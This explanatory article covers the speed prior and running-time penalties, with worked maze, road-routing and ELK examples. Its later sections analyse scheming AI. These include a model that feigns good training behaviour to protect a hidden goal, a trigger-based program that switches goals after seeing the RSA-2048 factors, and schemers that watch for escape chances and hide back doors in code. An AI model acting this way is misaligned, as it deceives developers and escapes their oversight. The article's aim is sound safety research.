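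The same construction shows that no polynomial-time learner eventually predicts every polynomial-time sequence well. Similarly, no computable learner can learn every computable sequence, so Solomonoff induction, which does, is not computable.

One way to avoid the problem is to fix a time limit in advance, as in a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that Filan and colleagues describe. The user chooses a polynomial as the limit. The method then runs in polynomial time and predicts sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within that limit while reading only a small amount of stored information. It may fail on sources that need a larger polynomial. S_Kt covers them all without a preset limit, but it takes far longer to compute.

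If some program prints a sequence in polynomial time, a learner can also compute the S_Fast predictions for that sequence in polynomial time, while the known method for S_Kt still takes exponential time. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the polynomial depends on the sequence, and no single polynomial works for all such sequences.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) looks for a faster method on a quantum computer. Its simplified version of S_Fast includes only programs exactly as long as the string and stops after n² phases. An ordinary computer needs about n⁴·2^n steps for this version, and a quantum computer needs about n⁴·2^(n/2). The quantum computer's running time is still exponential, and the simplified version is not guaranteed to be close to S_Fast.

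Drawing samples may be more useful than calculating probabilities. Schmidhuber's coin-tossing procedure samples from S_Fast without working out the probability of any string. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses a similar idea for learning under a fixed time limit. Roughly speaking, the probabilities could be computed efficiently only if there were no one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The paper's method avoids this obstacle because it needs only approximate samples from the distribution.

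### A second meaning of the name

In AI safety writing, "speed prior" often has a much broader meaning. Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* uses it for any training process that favours programs that do less computation. *Musings on the Speed Prior* includes penalties on the average or maximum number of steps, and on circuit size or depth. *Training trace priors and speed priors* uses the term for a penalty on depth.

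Penalties on circuit depth and circuit size can give very different results. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a circuit can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. A penalty on depth counts the ten rounds, while a penalty on size counts all 1,023 additions.

Running time alone cannot define a prior. Infinitely many programs can finish in the same number of steps, since a program may contain any amount of code that never runs. If weight depended only on running time, they would all get the same weight, and the total would be infinite. Hubinger notes that a prior based on running time must therefore include something like a length penalty. A penalty on circuit size already includes one, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length.

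The theorems about S_Fast and S_Kt do not automatically apply to the broader class, because their proofs depend on both priors penalising the logarithm of running time together with program length. A penalty on circuit depth would need its own proof that the learner makes few errors.

Some readers have objected to the broader usage. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* called it "pretty nonstandard" to count circuit size and depth as speed priors. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* introduces the speed prior as a possible technique against deceptive AI systems and does not mention Schmidhuber's definition. A reader found this confusing because the name already referred to a specific construction from 2000, and suggested writing "a speed prior" for the general idea.

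## How the weight on running time decides between search and stored heuristics

The work of finding good actions can happen during training or while the trained program runs. If training does most of the work, the program only has to apply stored answers or rules. Otherwise it needs a search procedure and enough time to run it. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised in 2019 that a length penalty favours search and a time penalty disfavours it. The hypothesis rests on two arguments.

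The argument from program length treats a search program as a compressed policy. No program could list a good move for every chess position, but a procedure that looks ahead and compares positions is short and works for all of them. A search program can also learn the important features of its surroundings as it runs, so training does not have to store them. Compression only helps if the task has some structure, and random labels have none.

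According to the argument about running time, search is work left for the program to do when it runs. If running the program takes a lot of computation, finding useful rules during training can reduce it. Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers in 2019 used far more computation to train most models than to run them. They thought this generally favoured networks of finely tuned heuristics.

They also pointed out a difference between evolution and gradient descent. Evolution selects DNA, and a short stretch of DNA has to specify a whole brain, which creates strong pressure towards compression. Gradient descent sets each weight of a network directly, so it lacks this particular pressure. Limits on model size and penalties on large weights may still favour compressed solutions, but nobody has shown that they do so as strongly.

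### Why varied tasks favour search

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of how the number of different tasks affects the balance between search and stored heuristics. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking the best of 1,024 policies, for example, takes 10 bits.

Suppose the environment has N different instances, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend. It can build a program that performs x bits of optimisation each time it runs, which uses up f(x) of the P bits. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning stored responses, and they have to be split among the N instances. Each instance therefore receives

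(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training selects the amount of runtime search that makes this total as large as possible:

x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], with f(x) ≤ P.

Tuning is divided by N, but runtime search is not, because the program can apply all of it to the current instance. If f is smooth, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N, so more runtime search is worthwhile until the next bit of it would use up N bits of training.

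For illustration, take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Instances (N) | Runtime search (x*) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds 0.25 per cent to the total when there are ten instances, but makes the total ten times as large when there are a thousand. In the latter case, training uses all its resources to build the search.

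In this model, running time only sets an upper limit on x. A program that tries candidates and keeps the best needs about 2^x tries to perform x bits of optimisation, so if it has time for 2^20 tries, x cannot exceed 20. With a thousand instances, each would then get 20 bits from search and 9.6 from tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the web version of this part of the paper, disputed several of them. One reader called it "blatantly false" that the effort needed to build an optimiser, f(x), does not depend on the environment. Finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, so a good optimiser needs information about the kind of problem it will face. A co-author replied that f(x) only has to be *relatively* independent of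 the environment, since environments should differ mainly in how much optimisation they require. The reader had the opposite intuition, and the exchange ended without agreement.

Another reader objected that not every instance needs its own policy. The language model GPT-2 performed well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. This seems the more serious objection, because N belongs in the denominator only if tuning for one instance doesn't help with the others. If a thousand tasks fall into groups of a hundred, and the tasks in each group share their useful rules, the effective N is closer to ten.

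People also disagree about whether varied tasks require search. Hubinger and colleagues gave Go, chess and shogi as examples, since the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. A commenter thought that a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. A coauthor recalled that the game-playing program AlphaZero, without its tree search, was about as good as an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman.

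Another commenter proposed a game in which heuristics should fail. On each turn, a player adds A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first bit of the string determines the winner. If the string starts empty, there are only 1,024 possible games, so a stored table would be enough. The commenter also suggested a one-player version with a random starting string, where a table would have to cover every possible start. A program that plays without computing any hashes wins about half the time. A program that tests whole sequences of moves needs about two tries on average to find a winning sequence. The first commenter accepted the counterexample but did not consider the game realistic, and admitted not knowing how to define "realistic".

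### Ten mazes and a thousand mazes

The toy model counts training effort, whereas complexity measures count program length and running time. A made-up example shows how the balance between search and stored heuristics then depends on w, the exchange rate between length and time.

Suppose a program has to solve N mazes, and writing down the route through each one takes 200 bits. A stored table of routes is 100 + 200N bits long and takes 2^8 steps per maze. A path-finder is 2,000 bits long for any N and takes 2^20 steps per maze, which is 4,096 times as many as the table, or twelve doublings.

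With nine mazes or fewer, the stored table is shorter and faster than the path-finder, so every measure that counts length and time favours the table. With ten mazes, the table is 100 bits longer than the path-finder, and with a thousand, 198,100 bits longer.

Suppose first that the measure charges once, for the logarithm of the total time. Levin complexity does this if a program prints all N routes as one long string. The total times are N·2^8 and N·2^20, and their logarithms differ by 12 whatever N is. The stored table therefore has the lower cost only if

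12w > 200N − 1,900.

The stored table has the lower complexity only when w, the weight on running time, is above about 8.3 for ten mazes or about 16,500 for a thousand. At w = 1, the path-finder has the lower complexity in both cases. With ten mazes, its complexity is about 2,023, compared with 2,111 for the stored table.

A measure could instead charge for the logarithm of the time on each maze and add up the charges. The path-finder's extra charge is then 12w per maze, and the condition becomes

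12wN > 200N − 1,900.

With ten mazes, the threshold falls to about 0.83. At w = 1, the stored table now has the lower total, 2,180 against 2,200 for the path-finder. At w = 1/2, the weight implied by Schmidhuber's original Speed Prior, the path-finder has the lower total again, 2,100 against 2,140. Changing the reference machine could also reverse the ranking, since it can change w.

With a thousand mazes, the threshold is about 16.5. It cannot exceed 200/12, or about 16.7, because each additional maze adds 200 bits to the stored table and twelve doublings to the path-finder's charge. Above that rate, the measure favours the stored table however many mazes there are. When the charge applies only once, enough mazes will always favour search. The 2019 toy model's conclusion that more variety favours search therefore depends on the charge for running time not growing with the number of tasks.

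The measure could also add a fixed amount for every step instead of for every doubling of the running time. The path-finder takes 1,048,320 more steps than the stored table on each maze. If the measure counts the steps on all the mazes, the stored table has the lower total for ten mazes when the weight is above one bit per 104,832 steps, and for a thousand mazes when it is above one bit per 5,292 steps. At one bit per step, the stored table always has the lower total. For a thousand mazes, its total would be 456,100 bits, while the path-finder's would be over a billion.

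Some measures add a penalty for each step but count only the steps taken for the slowest single answer. Allender's measure, which counts the time to produce a single bit of output, roughly does this. Circuit size is similar, since every input uses the same gates. If such a measure adds one bit per step, the path-finder has the lower complexity once there are more than 5,251 mazes.

| Form of the charge | Stored table wins with 10 mazes if | Stored table wins with 1,000 mazes if | Threshold as mazes are added |
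|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of total time, once | w > 8.3 | w > 16,500 | rises without limit |
| Logarithm of time, on each maze | w > 0.83 | w > 16.5 | levels off at 16.7 |
| Every step on every maze | more than 1 bit per 104,832 steps | more than 1 bit per 5,292 steps | levels off at 1 bit per 5,242 steps |
| Every step on the slowest maze | more than 1 bit per 10,483 steps | more than 1 bit per 5.3 steps | rises without limit |

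The effect of a running-time penalty therefore depends as much on its form as on its weight. The penalty can increase with each step or with each doubling of the number of steps, and it can apply once or to every input.

Hubinger and colleagues speculated in the 2019 paper that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can ever be a search program. If each step and each stored bit took about one gate, the path-finder would need fewer gates than the stored table for 6,000 mazes. A penalty on circuit size can therefore favour search over plain memorisation. The conjecture could still hold, because some third circuit could be smaller than both.

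Memory can also reduce the time spent on search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty is weaker for a program that can save intermediate results. If the same ten mazes come up a hundred times each, a path-finder that stores its answers searches ten times instead of a thousand, and its total running time falls by a factor of almost a hundred.

### Search with stored guidance

So far, the choice has been between a program with no built-in information about its mazes and one that only looks up answers. Most practical search methods fall between these two, which was the main point in a 2022 exchange about whether training would produce search at all.

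Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that the compression argument fails when a program has a fixed amount of computation, because evaluating each candidate uses computation that could have gone into a better policy. Vendrov expects something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" in most networks, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit. Vendrov's example is an agent in randomised mazes, where there are no shortcuts to learn and search carries little or no penalty.

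johnswentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* that efficient search evaluates few complete plans. It uses heuristics to ignore most of the possibilities, and a search program can generate some of these heuristics itself by dropping constraints from the problem. For example, if the program ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line roughly indicates which branch to explore first. The path-finding method A* uses distances this way.

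A heuristic of this kind depends on the environment but very little on the particular goal. Straight-line distance is useful for many starts and finishes, so a program can store the rule once and use it in every maze. This persuaded Vendrov that training could produce methods like A*, "despite their computational overhead". Vendrov still rejected the original compression argument because, in Vendrov's view, training favours small weights rather than short descriptions.

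Suppose we add such a program to the maze example, with 400 bits of general rules about mazes that reduce the path-finder's running time from 2^20 steps to 2^14. With a thousand mazes and w = 1, the complexity of each program is as follows.

| Program | Length | Steps per maze | Cost, charged once | Cost, charged on each maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain path-finder | 2,000 | 2^20 | 2,030 | 22,000 |
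| Guided path-finder | 2,400 | 2^14 | 2,424 | 16,400 |
| Stored table | 200,100 | 2^8 | 200,118 | 208,100 |

The guided path-finder has the lowest score when w is between about 0.07 and 33 if the charge applies to each maze, or between about 67 and 33,000 if it applies once. In both cases, w has to be twice as high as before for the stored table to have the lowest score. With only ten mazes, the guided path-finder never has the lowest score, because the stored table is shorter and faster.

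With many programs of this kind available, raising w would probably cause a gradual shift from search toward stored rules. Vendrov also treats search as a matter of degree, and would hardly describe a program as searching if it took five small improvement steps from a very good starting point. But even a little search matters for questions about goals. The guided path-finder still represents the exit as its target and looks for ways to reach it, so it is a search program by the 2019 definition.

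People may also combine search with stored heuristics. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes the brain as having a huge memory but very slow serial computation, which makes storing information easier than doing long calculations. Humans are the 2019 paper's main example of search programs, even though brains would be expected to contain only heuristics if this strongly favoured fast algorithms. Vendrov estimates that a person working on a problem evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities, where A* might evaluate millions.

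*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that, in an idealised search through programs, each bit of stored information that past data provide about the solution halves the search time. Ten bits make the search about a thousand times faster.

This gives a rough rule for when to store hints about particular mazes. Suppose a program stores k bits about each of N routes, and each bit halves the search. The hints add kN bits to the program. If the charge for running time applies to each maze, the hints save k doublings N times, so they are worth storing when w is above 1. If the charge applies once, they save k doublings in total, so w has to be above N. The stored table saves far fewer doublings per bit. It uses 200 bits per maze to save twelve doublings, because most of those bits record turns that the path-finder could have worked out quickly from the walls.

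### The same trade-off on real roads

Designers of car route planners face this choice at full scale. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions, timing them on the same processor.

| Method | Storage (GiB) | Preparation time | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | none | 2.2 seconds |
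| Contraction hierarchies | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | 18.8 | 37 minutes | 0.56 microseconds |
| Full table | 1.2 million | 145.5 hours | 0.06 microseconds |

Dijkstra's algorithm, a plain search, works outwards from the starting point and examines 9.3 million junctions for an average query. Contraction hierarchies add precomputed shortcuts to the map, so the search examines only 280. Hub labels replace the search with stored distances from each junction to a selection of others. The full table stores the answer for every pair of junctions. It would need more than a petabyte of memory, so the researchers estimated its figures.

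The first savings in time need by far the least extra storage. Contraction hierarchies are about 20,000 times faster than plain search, or fourteen doublings in speed, and use the same amount of storage after rounding. Hub labels gain nearly eight more doublings for 18 GiB. The full table gains only about three more, for over a million GiB.

At w = 1, the result again depends on whether running time is counted once or for every query. If it is counted once, saving fourteen doublings offsets only fourteen bits of program length. Even a handful of stored shortcuts would take more bits than that, so plain search has the lowest total. If it is counted for every query, and users ask about each of the 324 trillion pairs of junctions once, hub labels have the lowest total of the four. The full table stores 32 bits per pair to save about three doublings, so it would need a w of about 10 to do better.

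Neither Levin complexity nor a speed prior includes preparation time. A variant of hub labels answers queries in 0.25 microseconds and uses slightly less storage, but takes 60 hours to prepare. For a neural network, preparation time corresponds to the work of finding the program through training. Two solutions with the same length and speed could differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

Stored answers also go out of date when traffic changes travel times, and the full table stays wrong until someone recomputes it. One of the slower search-based methods in the survey takes 1.65 milliseconds per query but can adopt a completely new set of travel times in about 0.37 seconds. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this advantage to search in unfamiliar situations. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) still describes label-based methods as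 much faster than search but needing more storage.

A time limit can make a longer program preferable to a shorter one even when neither program searches. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, and picks the one with the smallest sum of program length and average number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. The length of the chosen program is the "epiplexity" of the data.

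The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, shows how a program can need to be longer when it has less time to run. A short program can predict the grid far into the future by applying the rule repeatedly, if it has enough time. With less time, a program has to be much longer, because it must recognise recurring patterns such as gliders, which move across the grid, and know what happens when they collide. The researchers could not prove that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they trained transformers on a similar one-dimensional system and estimated that the models without enough computation to simulate each step learned more structure.

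Another of their experiments used a system with no known patterns to exploit and hid some bits of the starting state. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. The researchers inferred from this growth that the network was trying every possible value of those bits, but they did not observe this directly.

### When speed outweighs everything else

In the maze example, a high enough weight on running time favours the stored table under every form of the penalty. *Musings on the Speed Prior* claims more generally that a strong enough bias towards speed "just" gives a lookup table that memorises everything. Such a table is useless for inputs that were not in training.

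A weaker bias can cause a less obvious version of the same problem. The essay describes perfect spheres bouncing in a box, where nearly all collisions during training are between close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres start to mix.

For a thousand spheres with ten neighbours each, the faster program checks 5,000 pairs instead of 499,500, which saves between six and seven doublings of running time. At w = 1, charging once for the whole simulation would therefore justify only about six extra bits of program, probably too few to specify which spheres are neighbours. Charging at each of a thousand moments would justify more than 6,000 bits. More varied training data would count against a program that ignored distant spheres, since it would make mistakes once the data included enough mixing.

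One reader of the essay pointed out that the claim about lookup tables does not always hold for circuit depth. A gate with two inputs can only choose between two things at once, so selecting one of n entries takes a number of layers that grows with log n. For a million entries, that is about twenty rounds of selection. But a circuit that only reports whether a number is odd can read the last binary digit, at a depth that does not depend on the size of the table it replaces. In that case, even an extremely strong penalty on depth would favour the rule over the table.

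Hubinger replied that the claim assumes a task too complicated for a circuit of depth log n, and called this "a very mild assumption for any realistic task". The reader's example is correct, but it gives little reason to expect search, because a rule shallower than a lookup table has to be very shallow, which leaves little room for comparing possible actions.

A depth penalty still penalizes search less than a penalty on total steps does, because a circuit can explore many routes at once. In a maze with 1,000 squares, a circuit can find all pairs of squares connected by at most one move, then at most two, then four, and so on. Ten rounds cover every possible route, and each round takes about eleven layers, so about 110 layers are enough to determine whether the exit can be reached from any given square. A table of a thousand mazes would probably be shallower, but the difference in depth is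 far smaller than the twelve doublings between the two programs in the original example.

The same reader proposed measuring speed differently, by counting the time signals take to travel along wires. Distant entries in a large table take longer to reach. In three dimensions, lookup time grows at least with the cube root of the number of entries, or with the square root if heat limits how densely the components can be packed. For a billion entries, log n is only 30, but the cube root is 1,000 and the square root is about 32,000. Under this measure, a calculation can score better than a giant table even when only speed counts. The road survey's estimate of 0.06 microseconds for its full table has a similar caveat, because it is the time for one memory access on an ordinary server, and a machine with a petabyte of memory would probably be slower.

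## How the weight decides which goal a search program has

The path-finder in the maze examples has its target, the exit, written into its code. When a network learns to search, training has to supply the goal. Training could store a goal that matches the training objective, which takes more bits. Or it could store a shorter, unrelated goal. The program would then be a schemer, and it would have to work out on every run that doing well in training helps with that goal, which takes more time.

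Suppose training rewards a coding assistant for code that passes its tests and follows the user's instructions. One search program stores a description of such code and looks for code that fits it. Another stores only the goal of making many copies of itself. It reasons that developers will retrain or discard a model that codes badly, infers from the task what they reward, and then looks for the same code as the first program. Both programs get the same score, but the first is longer and the second is slower, so w, which sets how length trades off against running time, can determine which has the lower complexity.

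### Three programs with the same search

An anonymous essay from 2022, which Carlsmith cites, compares three programs of this kind. All three have the same search procedure and the same knowledge of the world, including that there is a world outside training.

The first program stores a proxy goal that fits the training objective and pursues it directly. The essay calls this program "honest", although its goal may differ from the intended one outside training. The second stores only the simplest possible goal. Each time it runs, it reasons that it has to pass training to reach the outside world, works out what the current task rewards, and pursues that.

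The third program stores both goals and a check for whether it is still in training. The check might look for something that training data is very unlikely to contain, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The program pursues the proxy goal until the factors appear, then switches to the simple goal.

Let the shared search and knowledge take m bits, the proxy goal g bits, the simple goal s bits and the check c bits. The search itself takes T steps.

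| Program | Length | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Stored proxy goal | m + g | T |
| Simple goal, with reasoning at runtime | m + s | T + reasoning |
| Both goals and a check | m + g + s + c | T + check |

The third program is longer and slower than the first, so its complexity is higher however length and running time are weighted. The author concludes that a preference for short, fast programs would not produce it, though it might still arise from the order in which training builds a network's abilities.

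This leaves the first two. If the schemer saves d bits (d = g − s) and takes r times as long, it has the lower cost when

d > w · log2 r.

One reader of the essay doubted that the schemer saves all of g, because it also has to identify the training objective to score well. If it needs a stored pointer for that, most of the saving disappears. The comparison therefore assumes that a program can work out the objective from its surroundings.

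But if finding out what the environment rewards is easy, other programs can do it too, as the author pointed out in reply to another reader. A program could store the goal "find out what this environment rewards and do it". This seems simpler than having a different goal and working out that the way to achieve it is to find out what the environment rewards.

### Fifty bits against one doubling

The table below gives the value of w above which the stored goal has the lower cost.

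| Schemer's running time, relative to the stored-goal program | Doublings | Threshold if the schemer saves 5 bits | Threshold if it saves 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 times | 0.0014 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 2 times | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2^20 times (about a million) | 20 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Levin complexity sets w = 1, so a schemer that is 50 bits shorter than the stored-goal program has lower complexity unless it takes more than 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as long to run. If it takes only twice as long, the speed prior S_Kt gives it 2^49 times the prior weight of the stored-goal program. S_Fast, with w = 1/2, favours it even more.

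A simpler goal may save fewer than 50 bits. A network that already represents a million concepts needs only about 20 bits to pick out any one of them as its goal, so the saving could be at most about that much. Even with a 20-bit saving, the schemer could take a million times as long before Levin complexity favoured the stored goal. For the extra reasoning to matter, the penalty on running time has to be much heavier or take a different form.

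If the logarithmic charge applies to every run, as it did to every maze, the schemer has the lower total over N runs only if

d > w · N · log2 r.

At w = 1, a schemer that saves 50 bits but takes twice as long to run loses its advantage after 50 runs. If it takes only 0.1% longer, it loses the advantage after about 35,000 runs, which is a small number for neural network training.

A charge for every step can have a large effect even on a single run. Suppose the search takes a million steps and the schemer's reasoning adds another thousand. Levin complexity adds 0.0014 bits for the extra time, whereas a charge of one bit per step adds 1,000 bits, twenty times what the schemer saves. The schemer would have the lower total only if the charge were below one bit per 20 steps.

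Memory weakens both these charges, just as it weakens the charge for search. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a deceptive model could save its conclusion about the training objective and look it up on later runs. The anonymous author accepts that this applies to memory that persists between training episodes, and recommends that developers avoid such memory.

### Is it cheaper to store a fact than to work it out again?

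The anonymous author believes that for most reasonable exchange rates between program length and running time, storing a useful fact adds less to a program's complexity than deriving it again. A program that searches for the fact has to consider several candidates, whereas a program can read a stored fact almost immediately. The author also cites chess programs, whose heuristics programmers have steadily improved. An older program needs exponentially more computation to make up for a few years of these improvements. The author calls the intuition vague and asks readers for better evidence.

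The argument about candidates shows that deriving a fact takes more steps than storing it, but not that the extra steps raise a program's complexity by more than the saved bits lower it. Suppose a fact takes 10 bits to store. A program that has to guess it tries up to 1,024 candidates, and at 32 steps per check, the search takes up to 32,768 steps. If the program otherwise runs for only 32 steps, the search doubles its running time ten times, so storing and deriving the fact give the same complexity at w = 1. If the program already runs for 2^20 steps, the search adds only 3% to the running time, or 0.044 of a doubling, and storing the fact gives lower complexity only if w is above about 225.

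A program that searches for good actions probably already has a long running time, so a little more reasoning adds almost nothing to its complexity under a logarithmic charge. Under a charge for every step, the amount added doesn't depend on how long the rest of the program runs. Storing the ten bits then adds less than the extra reasoning does whenever the charge is above one bit per 3,277 steps.

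The chess evidence compares years of programmers' work with computing time, so estimating w from it would also require knowing how many bits the better heuristics add to a program. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns more generally that many arguments of this type lack formal proofs, and that it is unclear how well they carry over from Turing machines and circuits to neural networks.

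### Why a charge for time also favours proxy goals

Even when the schemer loses the three-program comparison, the winner has only a proxy goal. Penalizing running time can make it harder for training to find anything better, as Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a proxy goal as a form of precomputation. Training stores things that tend to go with the objective as goals, so the program does not have to work out the connection when it runs. The paper's example is human evolution. People want food and company and dislike pain, and these preferences helped their ancestors to reproduce. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out why each of these matters. A child would need to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

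Proxy goals can also be shorter. Hunger and pain are closely related to what the body senses, but early humans could not have learned about DNA from their surroundings, so a goal about genes would have needed an innate description of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues also note that there are many more proxy goals than faithful ones, so some proxy goals are probably simpler than any faithful goal.

A proxy goal whose program is shorter and faster than the faithful goal's has lower complexity at every weight w on running time. Only its mistakes in training count against it, and the number it can make while keeping the lower total depends on whether running time is counted once or on every run. Suppose the two programs have the same length, the faithful one takes four times as long to run, and each mistake adds ten bits to the proxy's total. If w = 1 and running time is counted once, the proxy saves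 log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a single mistake puts it behind. If running time is counted on each of 1,000 runs, the proxy saves 2,000 bits and stays ahead with up to 199 mistakes.

The per-run penalty that counts against a schemer after 50 runs can therefore also favour a proxy that fails almost one time in five. Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty "a double-edged sword" for this reason. They add that precomputation helps only if the proxy and the objective are correlated reliably enough. This means developers can work against bad proxies by varying the training tasks so that those proxies fail more often.

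The anonymous author accepts that penalizing running time would not solve this problem. For example, if developers tried to train an agent to accept correction, it might learn the simplest goal that made it appear to accept correction during training.

### Honest reporters and simulated humans

Research on getting AI systems to report what they know involves a similar choice between storing a connection and working something out at runtime. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK, 2021).

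ARC imagines an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. They hope for a direct translator, which finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and answers from it. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers in training, but if a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

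Whether a penalty on length favours the direct translator or the human simulator may depend on the size of the predictor. The simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world, and the size of that model is fixed. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. This seems shorter at first, but it may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, so for a large enough predictor the translator could be longer than the simulator.

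ARC was more hopeful about penalizing computation. The simulator has to run inference over its whole model of a human to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. As with the dictionary, though, translation may take longer with a larger predictor, while the simulator's time could stay the same if the training questions are easy enough for it to answer perfectly. ARC concluded that the training data would have to contain hard inference problems for which translation was the most efficient way to save time, and left this open for further research.

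Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the human simulator is a million bits long and takes 2^30 steps, and that the time penalty is counted once. A translator that is 200 bits longer but takes only 2^10 steps has lower complexity when w is above 10. If the translator is a million bits longer and still takes 2^10 steps, w has to be above 50,000. If the translator is longer and also takes more than 2^30 steps, the simulator has lower complexity at every value of w.

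Hubinger's main objection in *Musings on the Speed Prior* concerns the second case. The measure must also penalise length to avoid favouring a lookup table, but then a sufficiently complicated translator loses to the simulator. Hubinger had found many extra penalties that hurt the simulator more than the translator, but none that worked without also penalising length. ARC wanted a guaranteed solution, and this is a strong objection to speed as one. The objection is weaker if translators in real networks would be only moderately complicated.

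Rewarding speed can even favour the dishonest answer. ARC considered rewarding reporters that answer from early stages of the predictor's computation, on the theory that the predictor must compute whether a theft occurs before it can forecast the video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond in place, and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can compute that the camera will show no theft before it can compute whether one will happen. A reporter that answers as early as possible would say that the diamond is safe.

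The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), several families of proposals failed if the human simulator was much simpler and faster than the translator. For example, rewarding less predictable answers would not necessarily favour translators, even though they respond to hidden events. A simulator could earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal state to choose at random among stories that fit the video, while still being simpler and faster than a translator.

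### What a schemer has to think about

Carlsmith lists three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and a more straightforward model does not. The schemer has to conclude that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take power. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding a back door in code, and then it has to conceal what it did.

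The first of these may take very little reasoning. A capable model only has to infer that it will better achieve its goal if training leaves that goal alone and it gains power later. People who worry most about scheming tend to think the rest is easy as well, because they picture a model far more capable than its overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game against children.

Carlsmith finds this less plausible for models that are only somewhat better than humans. If developers often stage fake opportunities to escape, a schemer has to distinguish them from real ones. If it waits too long, it may help its developers make AI safer. If it spends too much effort on checking, its work suffers and training penalizes that. Active sabotage is harder still, because it requires the schemer to behave differently from a loyal model, which merely pretending to be loyal does not.

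Some of the penalty for a schemer's extra reasoning might be for length instead of running time. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning may need its own machinery in the network's weights. A schemer could save its decision to do well in training, but the saved decision might take up as much space as a stored goal, and the schemer would still have to keep checking for a chance to escape.

Carlsmith also attempts a rough calculation. Suppose a network performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith estimates, conservatively in his view, that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith would find it strange if saving 0.0001% of the parameters outweighed using 0.1% of the computation.

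Levin complexity gives the opposite answer. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, so the simpler goal saves a million bits even at one bit per parameter. Taking 0.1% longer adds only 0.0014 bits at w = 1, so w would have to be about 700 million for the extra reasoning to outweigh the saving. Carlsmith suggests elsewhere that the saving may be closer to 100 parameters, but w would still have to be about 70,000. But if the time penalty is added separately for each of a trillion inputs, a w of 0.0007 is enough to outweigh the million bits.

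Carlsmith's conclusion therefore depends on comparing percentages, and nobody has shown that gradient descent weighs length and time in that way. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and notes that it may not apply to networks that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with their work. Overall, Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but that both could be too small to matter.

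They would be too small if training has a lot of slack, meaning it does not optimise hard enough to remove minor inefficiencies. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) applies this point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The essay gives a 75% chance that if such a model started with a short passage of scheming, a similar amount of training would not remove it, even with a mild penalty on length. This is a prediction about a possible experiment, not a result. The essay's reasons for worrying less about scheming are mostly unrelated to speed.

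### Reward-seekers and collections of drives

The comparison so far has only two serious candidates, the schemer and the program with a stored proxy goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) add others in their behavioural selection model, which predicts an AI's motivations from which ones lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Three groups of motivations can do about equally well. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training. Schemers want some later consequence of being selected. "Kludges" are collections of narrower drives that together earn high reward.

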